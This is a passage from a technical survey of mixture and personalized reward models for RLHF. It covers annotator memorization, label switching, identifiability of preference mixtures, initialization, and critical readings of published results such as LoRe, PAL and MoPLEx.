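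Mixture weights give some protection against heads that memorize a single annotator. If a head has memorized one annotator and predicts everyone else's choices very badly, its weight grows only if its likelihood ratio, averaged over all $n$ annotators, is above 1, as in the calculation for a head with a small weight. Only the memorized annotator contributes much to that average, so that annotator's ratio has to exceed $n$. Five memorized coin flips give a ratio of 30, which is too low to sustain the head among 100 annotators, but ten give about 900 and fifteen give about 28,000.

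The E-step of MaxMin-RLHF lacks this protection because it has no mixture weight, so a head keeps an annotator whenever the ratio is above 1. Comparison-level assignment, as in *MiCRo*, weakens the loop because it doesn't multiply a person's choices together. One memorized choice gives odds of 2 to 1 and a responsibility of 0.66. The heads can still fit noisy labels, but they are less likely to specialize in particular people.

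### The likelihood is bounded but the rewards are not

In a Gaussian mixture, a component's mean can settle on one data point while its variance shrinks toward zero. The density at that point and the likelihood then grow without limit, so memorizing a single point gives a higher likelihood than any sensible fit. Neural density models can overfit in a similar way. *Fitting large mixture models using stochastic component selection* (2021) reports that some mixtures of normalizing flows, which are flexible neural densities, had very high training likelihoods but would have done poorly on test data.

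Bradley–Terry heads assign each binary choice a probability of at most 1, so memorizing a choice that would otherwise have a probability of 0.5 raises the log-likelihood by at most 0.69 nats.

The rewards have no such limit. Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that a head ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in every comparison it trains on. Doubling all the rewards then moves every probability $p$ of the chosen response closer to 1, so the likelihood has no maximum at finite rewards, and longer training keeps increasing their scale. The growth never stops, but it slows down because the gradient from each comparison is proportional to $1-p$.

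Data are often separable when heads have many features. A linear head with $d$ features can fit any labels on $d$ comparisons if the feature differences are linearly independent. With the 4,096 features of a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, one linear head could perfectly fit several thousand comparisons labeled by coin flip.

Larger rewards push the responsibilities closer to 0 or 1. Suppose two heads agree about four of an annotator's choices and disagree about the fifth, where the reward difference is $s$ under A and $-s$ under B. The odds in favor of A are $\sigma(s)/\sigma(-s) = e^s$. With $s = 1$, A's responsibility is 0.73. With $s = 5$ it is 0.993, so a single choice, perhaps a misclick, assigns the annotator almost entirely to A. Raising the temperature softens the responsibilities but does not remove the labels the heads have memorized.

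Theoretical guarantees usually rule out large rewards by assumption. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* limits every reward to between $-R$ and $R$, and its error bounds worsen with the factor $2 + e^{2R} + e^{-2R}$, which is about 9.5 for $R = 1$ and about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The factor arises because an almost certain choice gives little information about the exact difference in reward.

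### Which datasets make memorization easy?

Memorization is easiest when each annotator provides few comparisons and each head has many parameters. If the number of heads, K, is also close to the number of annotators, each head can fit one annotator, and the mixture becomes a set of individual models that share nothing.

A single prolific annotator can have the same effect on one head. Someone who made half of a head's comparisons supplies roughly half of its gradient, even though this person counts only once in the mixture weight. LoRe, a low-rank reward model, removes this imbalance by dividing each user's loss by the number of comparisons that user made. In EM, the E-step would need the same change, or a round could lower the objective.

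Memorization also depends on how much annotators overlap. When two people give opposite answers about the same pair of responses, one head cannot fit both. If only one person sees each prompt, these contradictions never arise, and a head can fit everyone's noise at once. *QuMAB* (2025), which models annotators' behavior, notes that in real crowdsourcing most items get labels from different and often disjoint groups of annotators. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, avoided this problem in their synthetic data by having 60 simulated users judge the same pool of responses. If each user had judged separate responses, one reward function could have fit everyone's judgments by recognizing which user had judged each response.

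Choosing a number of heads, K, far below the number of annotators makes memorization less likely. With 1,000 annotators and five heads, each head serves 200 people on average, and their accidental choices on shared prompts mostly cancel. But one head can still settle on a few people while the other four serve everyone else. And if the annotators label different prompts, a large head can memorize the choices of 200 people as easily as those of one.

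### Evidence from personalized reward models

The best measurements come from low-rank reward models, which have no E-step but must also fit many people from sparse labels. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) learns K basis reward functions on top of frozen features. Each user's reward is an average of these functions, using per-user weights that are nonnegative and sum to one.

Eldagla and colleagues trained LoRe on 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The median user had 225 comparisons. With five or more basis functions, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices and 61% of the held-out ones. The pretrained reward model predicted 64% of the held-out choices without further training. LoRe had at most 20 basis functions, so having at least ten times as many users as basis functions did not prevent memorization.

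With a single basis function, LoRe roughly matched the pretrained model. One function has 4,096 parameters, while eight have about 33,000, more than the roughly 27,000 training comparisons. Each user has only K weights, so most of the memorization must occur in the shared basis. A small number of shared functions can therefore memorize a dataset, but this doesn't show that any function specialized to one annotator.

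Eldagla and colleagues also built a rival model that splits each user's weights into a shared part and an individual deviation, and penalizes the size of both. It predicted 72.5% of training choices and 67% of held-out choices. Setting all the individual deviations to zero left held-out accuracy essentially unchanged, even for users with at least 250 comparisons, so the whole improvement came from a better pooled model.

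LoRe's much better original results are unreliable. Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues later found that the released code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen responses as plain text, so the model could distinguish them by punctuation. When they corrected the formatting, held-out accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to 59%. The held-out data contained the same artifact, so they had not revealed the error. The artifact had also made all the basis functions converge on the direction that encoded the formatting, which shows that a data-processing bug can also produce duplicate heads.

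PAL (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a mixture, since it learns K prototypes and represents each user as a blend of them. In simulations, learning diverse preferences could reduce accuracy when each user supplied too few samples. On real comparisons of summaries, models with one, five and ten prototypes had nearly the same accuracy on new comparisons from known users (59.3%, 59.7% and 59.5%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the labeling instructions may have suppressed differences between people.

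Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, reran PAL and LoRe on PRISM and on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with 40 regular annotators. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons from users in the training data:

| Dataset | Training data per person | Pooled model | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About three dialogues | 64.3% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 100 comparisons | 67.8% | 65.8% | 68.1% |
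| Reddit TL;DR | 150 comparisons | 68.1% | 66.3% | 68.5% |

On PRISM, both personalized models did worse than the pooled one. Cai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on sparse feedback, but they don't report training accuracy, which would test this directly. LoRe's lead on Reddit TL;DR is smaller than the variation between random splits.

Models with separate parameters for each annotator need much more data. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, describes separate prediction heads as hard to scale to thousands of annotators with sparse labels and presents shared embeddings as the alternative. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of four annotators per dataset, using hundreds of annotations from each. A shared model that received the annotator's identity as input was much worse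 at telling the annotators apart. Sharing parameters thus limits memorization but can also lose real differences between annotators.

### How many labels does each person need?

The number of comparisons needed to identify an annotator's type depends on how often the types disagree. Suppose two types disagree on some comparisons, where one picks the first response with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If the heads are accurate, each such comparison adds about 0.83 nats on average to the log-odds of the correct type, so about four of them typically give a responsibility of 0.95. If only one comparison in ten separates the types, the annotator needs about 35 comparisons in total.

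Eldagla and colleagues found something similar when they added an artificial preference to PRISM's response features, giving two groups of users exactly opposite tastes. Fifteen comparisons per user were enough for the model to learn this strong difference. Its test accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and it matched 99% of users to the correct group. On the unmodified datasets, they found no reliable benefit from individual terms, but they caution that weaker preferences, or ones that the features encode differently, could still exist.

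Fitting a model to a small sample of one user's labels can reduce its accuracy for that user. For 60 new users in Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues froze the shared part of the model and fitted only the individual deviation. Accuracy was 65.4% with five labels per user and 66.1% with 50, compared with 66.6% for the shared part alone. The shortfall at five labels is about the size of its reported uncertainty, but individual fitting did not beat the shared part alone at any of the four label counts.

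*P-GenRM* (2026), a personalized reward model that generates written judgments, needed far fewer labels. Its accuracy was 60% with one example comparison per user, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference. The model also groups users into prototypes. Accuracy was highest with 50 prototypes and slightly lower with 100 or 125, but the differences are too small to establish overfitting.

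With a fixed labeling budget, collecting more labels per annotator means using fewer annotators. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the training loss and the loss on the whole population. The bound shrinks toward zero as the number of annotators grows, but adding labels from the same annotators leaves a constant error. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is therefore smallest when an annotator is drawn anew for each label. But a mixture can't find types from only one binary choice per person. The bound applies when the model's adjustment for each person is already given, so it doesn't account for having to work out who belongs to which type. For a mixture, it makes sense to collect enough comparisons per person to identify their type and spend the rest of the budget on more people.

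### Which remedies work?

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from low-rank models, so their effect inside EM is partly a matter of derivation.

**Frozen features and low-rank structure.** Freezing the backbone, as PREC and *MiCRo* do, stops the heads from reshaping the features around particular annotators, but LoRe's results show that this isn't enough when thousands of features remain. A low-rank structure also limits how much each person's own parameters can memorize. In the analysis from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, one part of the error grows with the number of coefficients per person and shrinks only with the number of comparisons per person, so a person with eight coefficients needs far fewer comparisons than one with 4,096. The shared basis can still memorize, so it needs its own limit.

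**Weight decay.** A penalty on the size of the rewards gives separable data a finite solution. In the example of the five coin flips, if head A gives each flip the same reward difference $s$ and the penalty is $s^2/2$, the best $s$ is about 1.2. Each choice then has a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.99, and the odds in favor of A fall from 30 to about 8. A penalty five times as strong reduces them to 2.5. Weight decay weakens the false evidence but doesn't eliminate it. If the penalty has the same strength for every head, it shrinks the rewards most in heads with little data, including a head that has correctly found a small minority.

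The best empirical support for this remedy is that the penalized model beat LoRe by six points. The two models also differed in initialization, stopping rule and the signs they allowed for user weights, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Removing the penalty on individual deviations made no measurable difference, which suggests that the limits on the shared part were the important ones.

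*Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) uses priors for a similar purpose in an EM algorithm for noisy classification labels. The priors act like extra observations in the M-step, so a few real labels can't push an estimate to an extreme.

Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, is another standard defense against overfitting, but it can make a mixture ignore the choice of component. *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation* (2019) found that this happened in translation mixtures because noise in the responsibilities prevented consistent assignments. Turning dropout off in the E-step but keeping it in the M-step reduced the problem.

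**Early stopping.** Stopping each M-step after one epoch limits how closely a head can fit the data in that round. But if the head keeps its parameters between rounds, it still makes five passes over the data in five rounds, so the stopping rule has to track performance on held-out comparisons over the whole run. Eldagla and colleagues used this kind of stopping rule but did not test its effect separately.

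**Withheld comparisons.** The most direct remedy is to compute responsibilities on comparisons the heads have not trained on. The M-step would use one part of each annotator's data and the E-step the other. In the coin-flip example, the responsibility would usually fall from 0.97 to near zero, since the memorized choices don't help A predict new ones.

The method needs more data from each annotator. If four separating comparisons are enough to identify a type, an annotator would need about eight, half for each step. The method would also lose EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls, because the responsibilities would not be the posterior for the data in the M-step. Swapping the two halves after each round wouldn't prevent memorization, because a head would still fit the comparisons it was trained on in the previous round. A developer could instead train two copies of every head on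 opposite halves and use each copy to evaluate the half it had not seen. This doubles the training compute and requires matching the heads across the two copies. All comparisons for a given prompt should also go in the same half, or a head could memorize which response won.

No published mixture reward model appears to have tested this. Cai and colleagues come closest. They adapt each user's weights on 10% of that user's data and train the shared reward functions to predict the other 90%. When they instead trained each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1%. That change also removed the learned starting point for the weights, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of withholding data. Kumagai and colleagues similarly train their shared network on examples outside the EM fit, but their E-step and M-step still use the same labels.

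## Why do the learned types change from one run to the next?

If a developer trains the same mixture twice, changing only the random seed, heads with the same number usually don't match across the two runs. The second run may have found the same types in a different order, which is easy to fix by renumbering them. It may have stopped at a worse solution, in which case more runs are needed. Or both sets of types may fit the data equally well, in which case the developer needs different data because further training won't settle which set is right.

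### Renumbered heads

The mixture likelihood is a sum over heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Three distinct heads therefore have 3! = 6 numberings with the same likelihood, and twelve heads have about 479 million. Statisticians call this label switching.

*Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) points out that an analyst can ignore the numbering when the quantities of interest don't depend on it. The predicted probability of a choice and the reward of the worst-off type don't depend on the numbering, but the average of head 1 over five runs does. If head 1 prefers short answers in some runs and long ones in others, its average looks like a pooled model. A product that gives each user the policy of a numbered head also depends on the numbering, because the same number may refer to a different type after retraining.

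To undo a renumbering, count how many annotators each pair of heads has in common. Here are 100 annotators, each assigned to the likeliest head in two runs:

| | Run 2, head A | Run 2, head B | Run 2, head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, head 1 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Run 1, head 2 | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| Run 1, head 3 | 1 | 2 | 27 |

Pairing the heads in order (1 with A, 2 with B, 3 with C) makes the runs agree on only 33 annotators. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying them all. It turns each count into a cost by subtracting it from the largest count, 30, and then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from the whole row:

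| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 27 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 26 | 25 | 0 |

Every row and column now has exactly one zero, and the zeros mark the best pairing: 1 with B, 2 with A and 3 with C. Under this pairing, the runs agree on 85 annotators. In other tables, two rows can have their only zero in the same column, and the algorithm then keeps adjusting the entries until it can pick one zero per row and column. Its running time grows roughly as $K^3$, so matching twelve heads is fast.

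Stephens's classical relabeling method (2000) uses the responsibilities instead of hard assignments. *label.switching* (2015), which describes an R package for relabeling, explains that the method first averages the annotator-by-head tables of responsibilities under the current numbering. It then renumbers the heads in each table to bring it as close as possible to the average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and repeats both steps until nothing improves. Stephens designed the method for successive samples from one Bayesian model, but the same calculation works for separate training runs.

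Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the numbering in another way, by scoring each group of users with whichever policy in the ensemble suits it best. One policy can be used for several groups, so this score can miss duplicate heads that a one-to-one pairing would reveal.

Swapping component numbers matters even within one run when each number has a fixed meaning. *Learning from Imperfect Annotations* (Platanios, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2020) uses EM to infer a dataset's true labels and its annotators' reliability. With two classes, flipping all the true labels and reliabilities leaves the likelihood unchanged, but it turns a crowd that is mostly right into one that is mostly wrong. The paper replaces the first E-step with a majority vote, so EM starts near the solution in which the crowd is mostly right. In a reward mixture, a developer could assign a few annotators with known tastes to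 fixed heads.

### Different groups after matching

Suppose the first run above found three real types, with 35, 35 and 30 annotators, and a third run produced this:

| | Run 3, head A | Run 3, head B | Run 3, head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Head A has merged two types, and heads B and C share the remaining one. Renumbering the heads cannot fix this, and the best pairing of heads with types covers only 50 annotators. Jin and colleagues constructed a local maximum with the same structure for Gaussian mixtures.

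Agreement after matching is a slightly flattering measure, because the algorithm picks the most favorable pairing. With two heads, the better of the two pairings always covers at least half the annotators, even if the runs have nothing in common. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance and needs no pairing at all. It looks at pairs of annotators and asks how often two people who share a head in one run also share one in the other:

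$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S_1 + S_2) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{S_1 S_2}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the numbers of pairs that share a head in the first and second runs, respectively, $S$ is the number that share a head in both, and $E$ is the expected value of $S$ if the groupings were unrelated. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The 100 annotators form 4,950 pairs. In the example, 1,625 pairs share a type, 2,625 share a head in run 3, and 1,400 share both. Chance alone would give about 862, so the index is (1,400 − 862) / (2,125 − 862) = 0.43. The renumbered runs, which agreed on 85 annotators, have an index of 0.59.

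A low index of agreement between runs can exaggerate the instability, because annotators whose responsibilities are near one half switch heads after tiny changes in training, even when the heads themselves have hardly moved. The index is high but uninformative if one head absorbs every annotator in both runs, since the groupings are then identical.

When the groups really differ between runs, comparing the runs' likelihoods helps to find out why. The merged solution in the table fits the annotators' choices worse than the three true types do, so a developer who sees both runs can keep the better one. The comparison should use withheld choices, since a memorizing head can have an excellent training likelihood. It should also score each person's withheld choices together, as the annotator-level likelihood does. If runs with different groups score equally well, the data may not be enough to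 distinguish between them.

Neural preference mixtures show some evidence of this instability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, trained several mixtures with three random seeds each on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses per prompt on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each criterion served as a type. For EM-DPO, the standard deviation between seeds was 8.3 points on helpfulness and 7.4 on honesty, but only 0.9 on the average of all four criteria. The differences on individual criteria mostly canceled out, as they would if different runs had specialized in different criteria, so the runs would look stable from average accuracy alone. However, three seeds is a small sample, and the study doesn't compare the learned groups directly.

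### When opposite types leave no trace

A mixture is identifiable when no other set of types and weights would produce the same distribution of data. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) separates non-identifiability from label switching. Non-identifiability remains after the analyst puts the types in a fixed order and merges identical ones.

The simplest example comes from Chidambaram and colleagues. Let a person's reward be $\beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists known features of the prompt and response and $\beta$ is the weight that the person gives to each. Half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, $-\beta$. For any two responses, write $d$ for the difference between their features. The share of people who choose the first response is

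$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\beta^\top d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-\beta^\top d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta^\top d) + 1 - \sigma(\beta^\top d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A population split evenly between people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones produces the same distribution of anonymous comparisons as one split evenly between formal and casual tastes, or one in which everyone chooses by coin toss. Because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, the choice probabilities of two opposite groups average to 1/2 on every comparison. This also holds for a neural reward $r$ and its opposite $-r$, so every such pair of equally weighted heads has the same expected likelihood. The types learned in training therefore depend on the initialization and on noise in the sample, even if many people contribute one comparison each.

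Unequal shares break the exact tie. If a share $w$ of the people have weights $\beta$ and the rest have $-\beta$, the probability becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} + (2w-1)\big(\sigma(\beta^\top d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$. With $w = 0.6$, it stays between 0.4 and 0.6 however strongly people feel, whereas a single type with a strong preference would push it close to 0 or 1. For weak preferences, though, the mixture looks almost the same as a single type with weights $0.2\beta$, so distinguishing the two requires comparisons that people feel strongly about.

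*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that anonymous comparisons don't determine even the average reward across types, which a developer would need to train one policy for everybody. If each comparison is paired with another from the same person, the paper's method can correct the DPO objective to first order.

### What a third option adds

Now let each person choose a favorite from three responses. Suppose the rewards are 2, 0 and −2 for one type and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. The choice probabilities, which are proportional to the exponentials of the rewards, are:

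| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Opposite type | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Equal mixture | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Everyone indifferent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

People asked to compare any two of these responses would split evenly. When they choose among all three, few pick the compromise, which shows that there are two opposed groups.

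Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. Rewards are linear in known features, and each person makes one choice from at least three responses. With unlimited people, the choices then determine the whole distribution of $\beta$ if three further conditions hold:

- The moments of the distribution must not grow too fast (Carleman's condition). Any finite set of types satisfies this.
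- The features of the responses must range over an open set that includes zero.
- People's weights must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The condition on features is hard to satisfy literally with text, since a dataset contains a finite number of responses. The theorem also doesn't cover neural rewards, and Chidambaram and colleagues list that extension as an open question. Even where the theorem applies, it identifies the distribution of tastes in the population, not the type of any particular person, who has made only one choice.

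### Several comparisons from the same person

Binary comparisons can also identify a person's weights if that person makes enough of them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the weights follow from the log-odds of the person's choices, provided the feature differences span every dimension of $\beta$. This requires at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, and each choice probability has to be known exactly. They consider that unrealistic for rich reward models.

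A mixture needs much less, because it has to recover only K reward functions and can pool people to do it. Suppose that half the annotators pick the first response with probability 0.8 on every question and the other half with probability 0.2. Compare this with a population in which 36% do so with probability 0.9 and 64% with probability 0.275:

| Event | Types at 0.8 and 0.2 | Types at 0.9 and 0.275 |
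|---|---|---|
| One choice, first response picked | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Two choices, first response picked both times | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Three choices, first response picked every time | 0.260 | 0.276 |

With two choices per person, we can tell that people differ consistently, which is what the splitting condition derived earlier detects, but we can't determine which of the two populations is the real one. Three choices per person make this possible, but the difference is so small that detecting it at two standard errors would take about 3,000 annotators. With longer records, far fewer annotators are needed.

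When questions are interchangeable, $m$ choices per person determine only the first $m$ moments of the distribution of choice probabilities. K types have K probabilities and K − 1 free weights, or 2K − 1 unknowns in total, so identifying them requires at least 2K − 1 choices per person. That means three choices for two types and nine for five. A reward model that shares features across prompts may need fewer because the sharing imposes extra structure.

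### Theorems for mixtures of ranking models

Most identifiability theorems concern a fixed list of items, each with its own score, rather than a neural network. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings of such a list. It picks the top item with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then repeats this with the remaining items.

Zhao and colleagues prove that mixtures of K Plackett–Luce types over $m$ items are not identifiable in general when $m \le 2K - 1$. Their proof uses 2K types that differ only in the score they give one special item, with all other items sharing the same score. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the special item's position, so each type corresponds to a list of $m$ probabilities, one per position. These 2K lists must be linearly dependent when 2K exceeds $m$. The types with positive coefficients in that dependence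 form one mixture, those with negative coefficients form another, and both mixtures give every ranking the same probability. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the types can be chosen so that each mixture has K of them.

The bound is exact for two types, and four items are enough to identify them from complete rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that two types over four or more items are also identifiable from everyone's top three, or from single favorites if the choice sets include every size from two to four.

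These theorems concern identifiability without exceptions. Generic identifiability is a weaker property that allows exceptions, as long as parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being one. Zhao and colleagues prove it for full rankings of $m \ge 6$ items when K is at most $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$, which allows two types with six items, six with eight and 24 with ten. They apply both results to a published study that fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. The strict theorem rules out a general guarantee of identifiability for that model, and the generic theorem doesn't apply to fewer than six candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

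*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) settles a long-open question by showing that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types over at least five items is generically identifiable even from unlinked pairwise comparisons. Counting equations makes five plausible. Five items form ten pairs, each with an observable probability, which gives ten equations for nine unknowns (four free scores per type and one weight). Four items give only six equations for seven unknowns. Counting doesn't prove that the solution is unique, so Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to reduce the problem to checking one well-chosen example by computer.

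With two Bradley–Terry types and five or more items, aggregate pairwise data fail to identify the types' shares and preferences only in exceptional cases, such as when the two types have opposite preferences and equal shares. This qualifies the broader argument in the position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, such data cannot identify both their shares and their preferences at any sample size.

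Generic identifiability doesn't ensure that a realistic dataset can identify the types. A population split 51 to 49 between opposite tastes is outside the exceptional set, but distinguishing it from an even split would take an enormous amount of data. The theorem also assumes that people compare the same five items in all ten pairs. Preference datasets often have just two responses per prompt, which gives one equation for three unknowns. Only features shared across prompts can supply the missing constraints. Zhao, Liu and Xia characterize identifiability for mixtures whose items have features. This is closer to a reward model, but their features are known in advance, while a reward model's network learns them.

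### The personality experiment

The personality experiment of Chidambaram and colleagues, whose binary results appeared earlier, also tested the value of a third option. It used 990 short phrases from MPI, a personality dataset. Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits, so "act wild and crazy" counts as +1 for extraversion. The three personalities give these weights to the traits:

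| Personality | Share | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 30% | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each simulated user chose once, from either two or three phrases. When there are two phrases, the preferences of the two opposed personalities cancel out, and the probability of choosing the first phrase is $0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(t_3)$, where $t_3$ is the first phrase's reward minus the second's for personality 3. Choices between two phrases therefore contain information about personality 3 but not about the tastes of the other two.

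The next table compares the earlier accuracies with those for three options and for a simpler clustering method. For the k-means rows, the researchers sorted users into two clusters by the text they had chosen and trained a separate DPO model on each.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| K-means and DPO, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
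| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| K-means and DPO, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The pattern fits the theory. EM-DPO gained 6.9 points on personality 1 and 3.4 on personality 2 from the third option, and the k-means method gained about 1.5 on each. But the gains are modest. Models trained with the true labels still scored about 18 points higher on the opposed personalities, and EM-DPO did slightly worse on personality 3 with three options than with two.

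The results are also noisy. The evaluations used 256 examples, which implies a standard error of about three points, and the paper gives no error bars. Personalities 1 and 2 have opposite choice probabilities, so a single model's accuracies on them should add up to 100% on average, but in the table they add up to 104.4%. Choosing the best of several policies for each personality also inflates the ensembles' scores slightly. The 3.4-point gain and EM-DPO's lead of about two points over k-means with three options could therefore both be chance.

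On personality 1, k-means with three options had a larger reward margin (the average lead that a policy gives to the chosen phrase) than EM-DPO with three options, at 0.246 against 0.152. On personality 3, the single DPO model was the most accurate of the methods without true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues nonetheless describe EM-DPO with three options as the best performer on both accuracy and reward margin.

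More data or more rounds of EM might narrow the gap to the true-label models, since three options leave enough information across the population.

### Longer rankings in *MoPLEx*

Li and colleagues look for types in rankings of several responses. They give an example with four responses and two equally common types, one that ranks them A, B, C, D and another that ranks them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only two or three of the responses, the data look exactly the same as if the types were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both populations split evenly on A against B and on C against D. They differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, but a ranking of two or three responses can't include both pairs. A ranking of all four would distinguish the populations, as would separate comparisons of A against B and C against D by the same person, if the dataset records that one person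 made both.

They then trained Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model, on synthetic rankings with two, three or four planted types. With three or four types, the model assigned binary comparisons to types no better than chance, even with 100,000 comparisons. Longer rankings raised the accuracy. Part of this difference is unrelated to identifiability, because it is hard to tell from one binary choice who made it. If the types' tastes are independent, even perfect heads would assign only about 58% of single choices correctly with three types and 47% with four. But the model did no better than chance on binary comparisons, so its heads had not recovered the types.

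On real text, *MoPLEx* reached much higher clustering accuracy than earlier mixtures. The Persona dataset supplied binary comparisons from 12 user profiles:

| Method | UltraFeedback, 4 types | Persona, 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

The scores are computed after optimal matching, which inflates chance agreement when the test set is small. I estimate that random assignment would score roughly 28% on the 452 UltraFeedback test rankings and 18% on the 258 from Persona, so the three earlier methods did essentially no better than chance. The comparison puts MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO at a disadvantage because they normally pool each annotator's choices, and here every ranking is treated as if it came from a different person.

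*MoPLEx* lengthens short rankings by having the base model write extra responses and placing them all below the originals. This can't cure non-identifiability, although Li and colleagues present it as a cure. The base model writes the extra responses without knowing the annotator's type, and the rule for placing them is the same for everyone, so two mixtures that produce the same original rankings also produce the same lengthened ones. Their theorem covers rankings in which a generated response can come first, but the lengthened data contain no such rankings.

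The extra responses may still help as a mild regularizer, by training every head to usually score unselected text lower. Removing them lowered ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback from 75.0% to 70.7%, which was still about ten points above the best earlier mixture.

The Persona result needs another explanation. Each choice has only two outcomes, so if the 12 profiles are equally common and all see the same kinds of prompts and responses, no method can identify the right profile more than 2 times in 12, or 17%. Matching might add a few points. An accuracy of 57% is possible only if the prompts or responses differ between profiles. Such differences violate the assumption that people's tastes are independent of what they are shown, and *MoPLEx* may be using them to identify the profiles.

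## How much do initialization and warm starts help?

Heads initialized as exact copies stay identical, and if some heads start out better overall than others, one head can absorb every annotator. A good initialization makes all heads score responses the same way on qualities everyone likes, but differently on qualities people disagree about. No published study of mixture reward models appears to have varied only the initialization, so the case for most methods below rests on derivation.

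### How accurate must the first grouping be?

Suppose there are two equally common types. The first type picks the first response with probability 0.8, and the second type picks it with probability 0.2. If a developer's first grouping is only slightly better than chance, so that the first type makes up 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, heads fitted to these groups assign probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 to the first response.

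If an annotator picks the first response in 16 of 20 comparisons, the odds in favor of head 1 are $(0.56/0.44)^{12} \approx 18$, so its responsibility is 0.95. After a single E-step, more than 99% of annotators with 20 comparisons have a responsibility above 0.5 for the correct head. A poor start is good enough here because each annotator provides so much evidence.

With one comparison per person, EM does not change the heads. Head 1 has responsibility 0.56 for everyone who picked the first response and 0.44 for everyone else, and refitting the heads with these weights returns exactly 0.56 and 0.44. The likelihood is flat, so the final types are the ones the developer chose at initialization.

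This example has only one question and one taste. When heads have thousands of features, two groups of people also differ by chance in many irrelevant directions, and the initial groups have to differ in taste by more than this noise. Random groups are a weak start because the share of the first type typically differs by about three percentage points between random halves of 1,000 annotators, compared with 20 in the example.

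### Random heads, copies and restarts

Randomly initialized output layers differ from the start, but none has learned the preferences that all annotators share. The first to learn them fits every annotator better than the other layers do, which is how an absorbing head forms.

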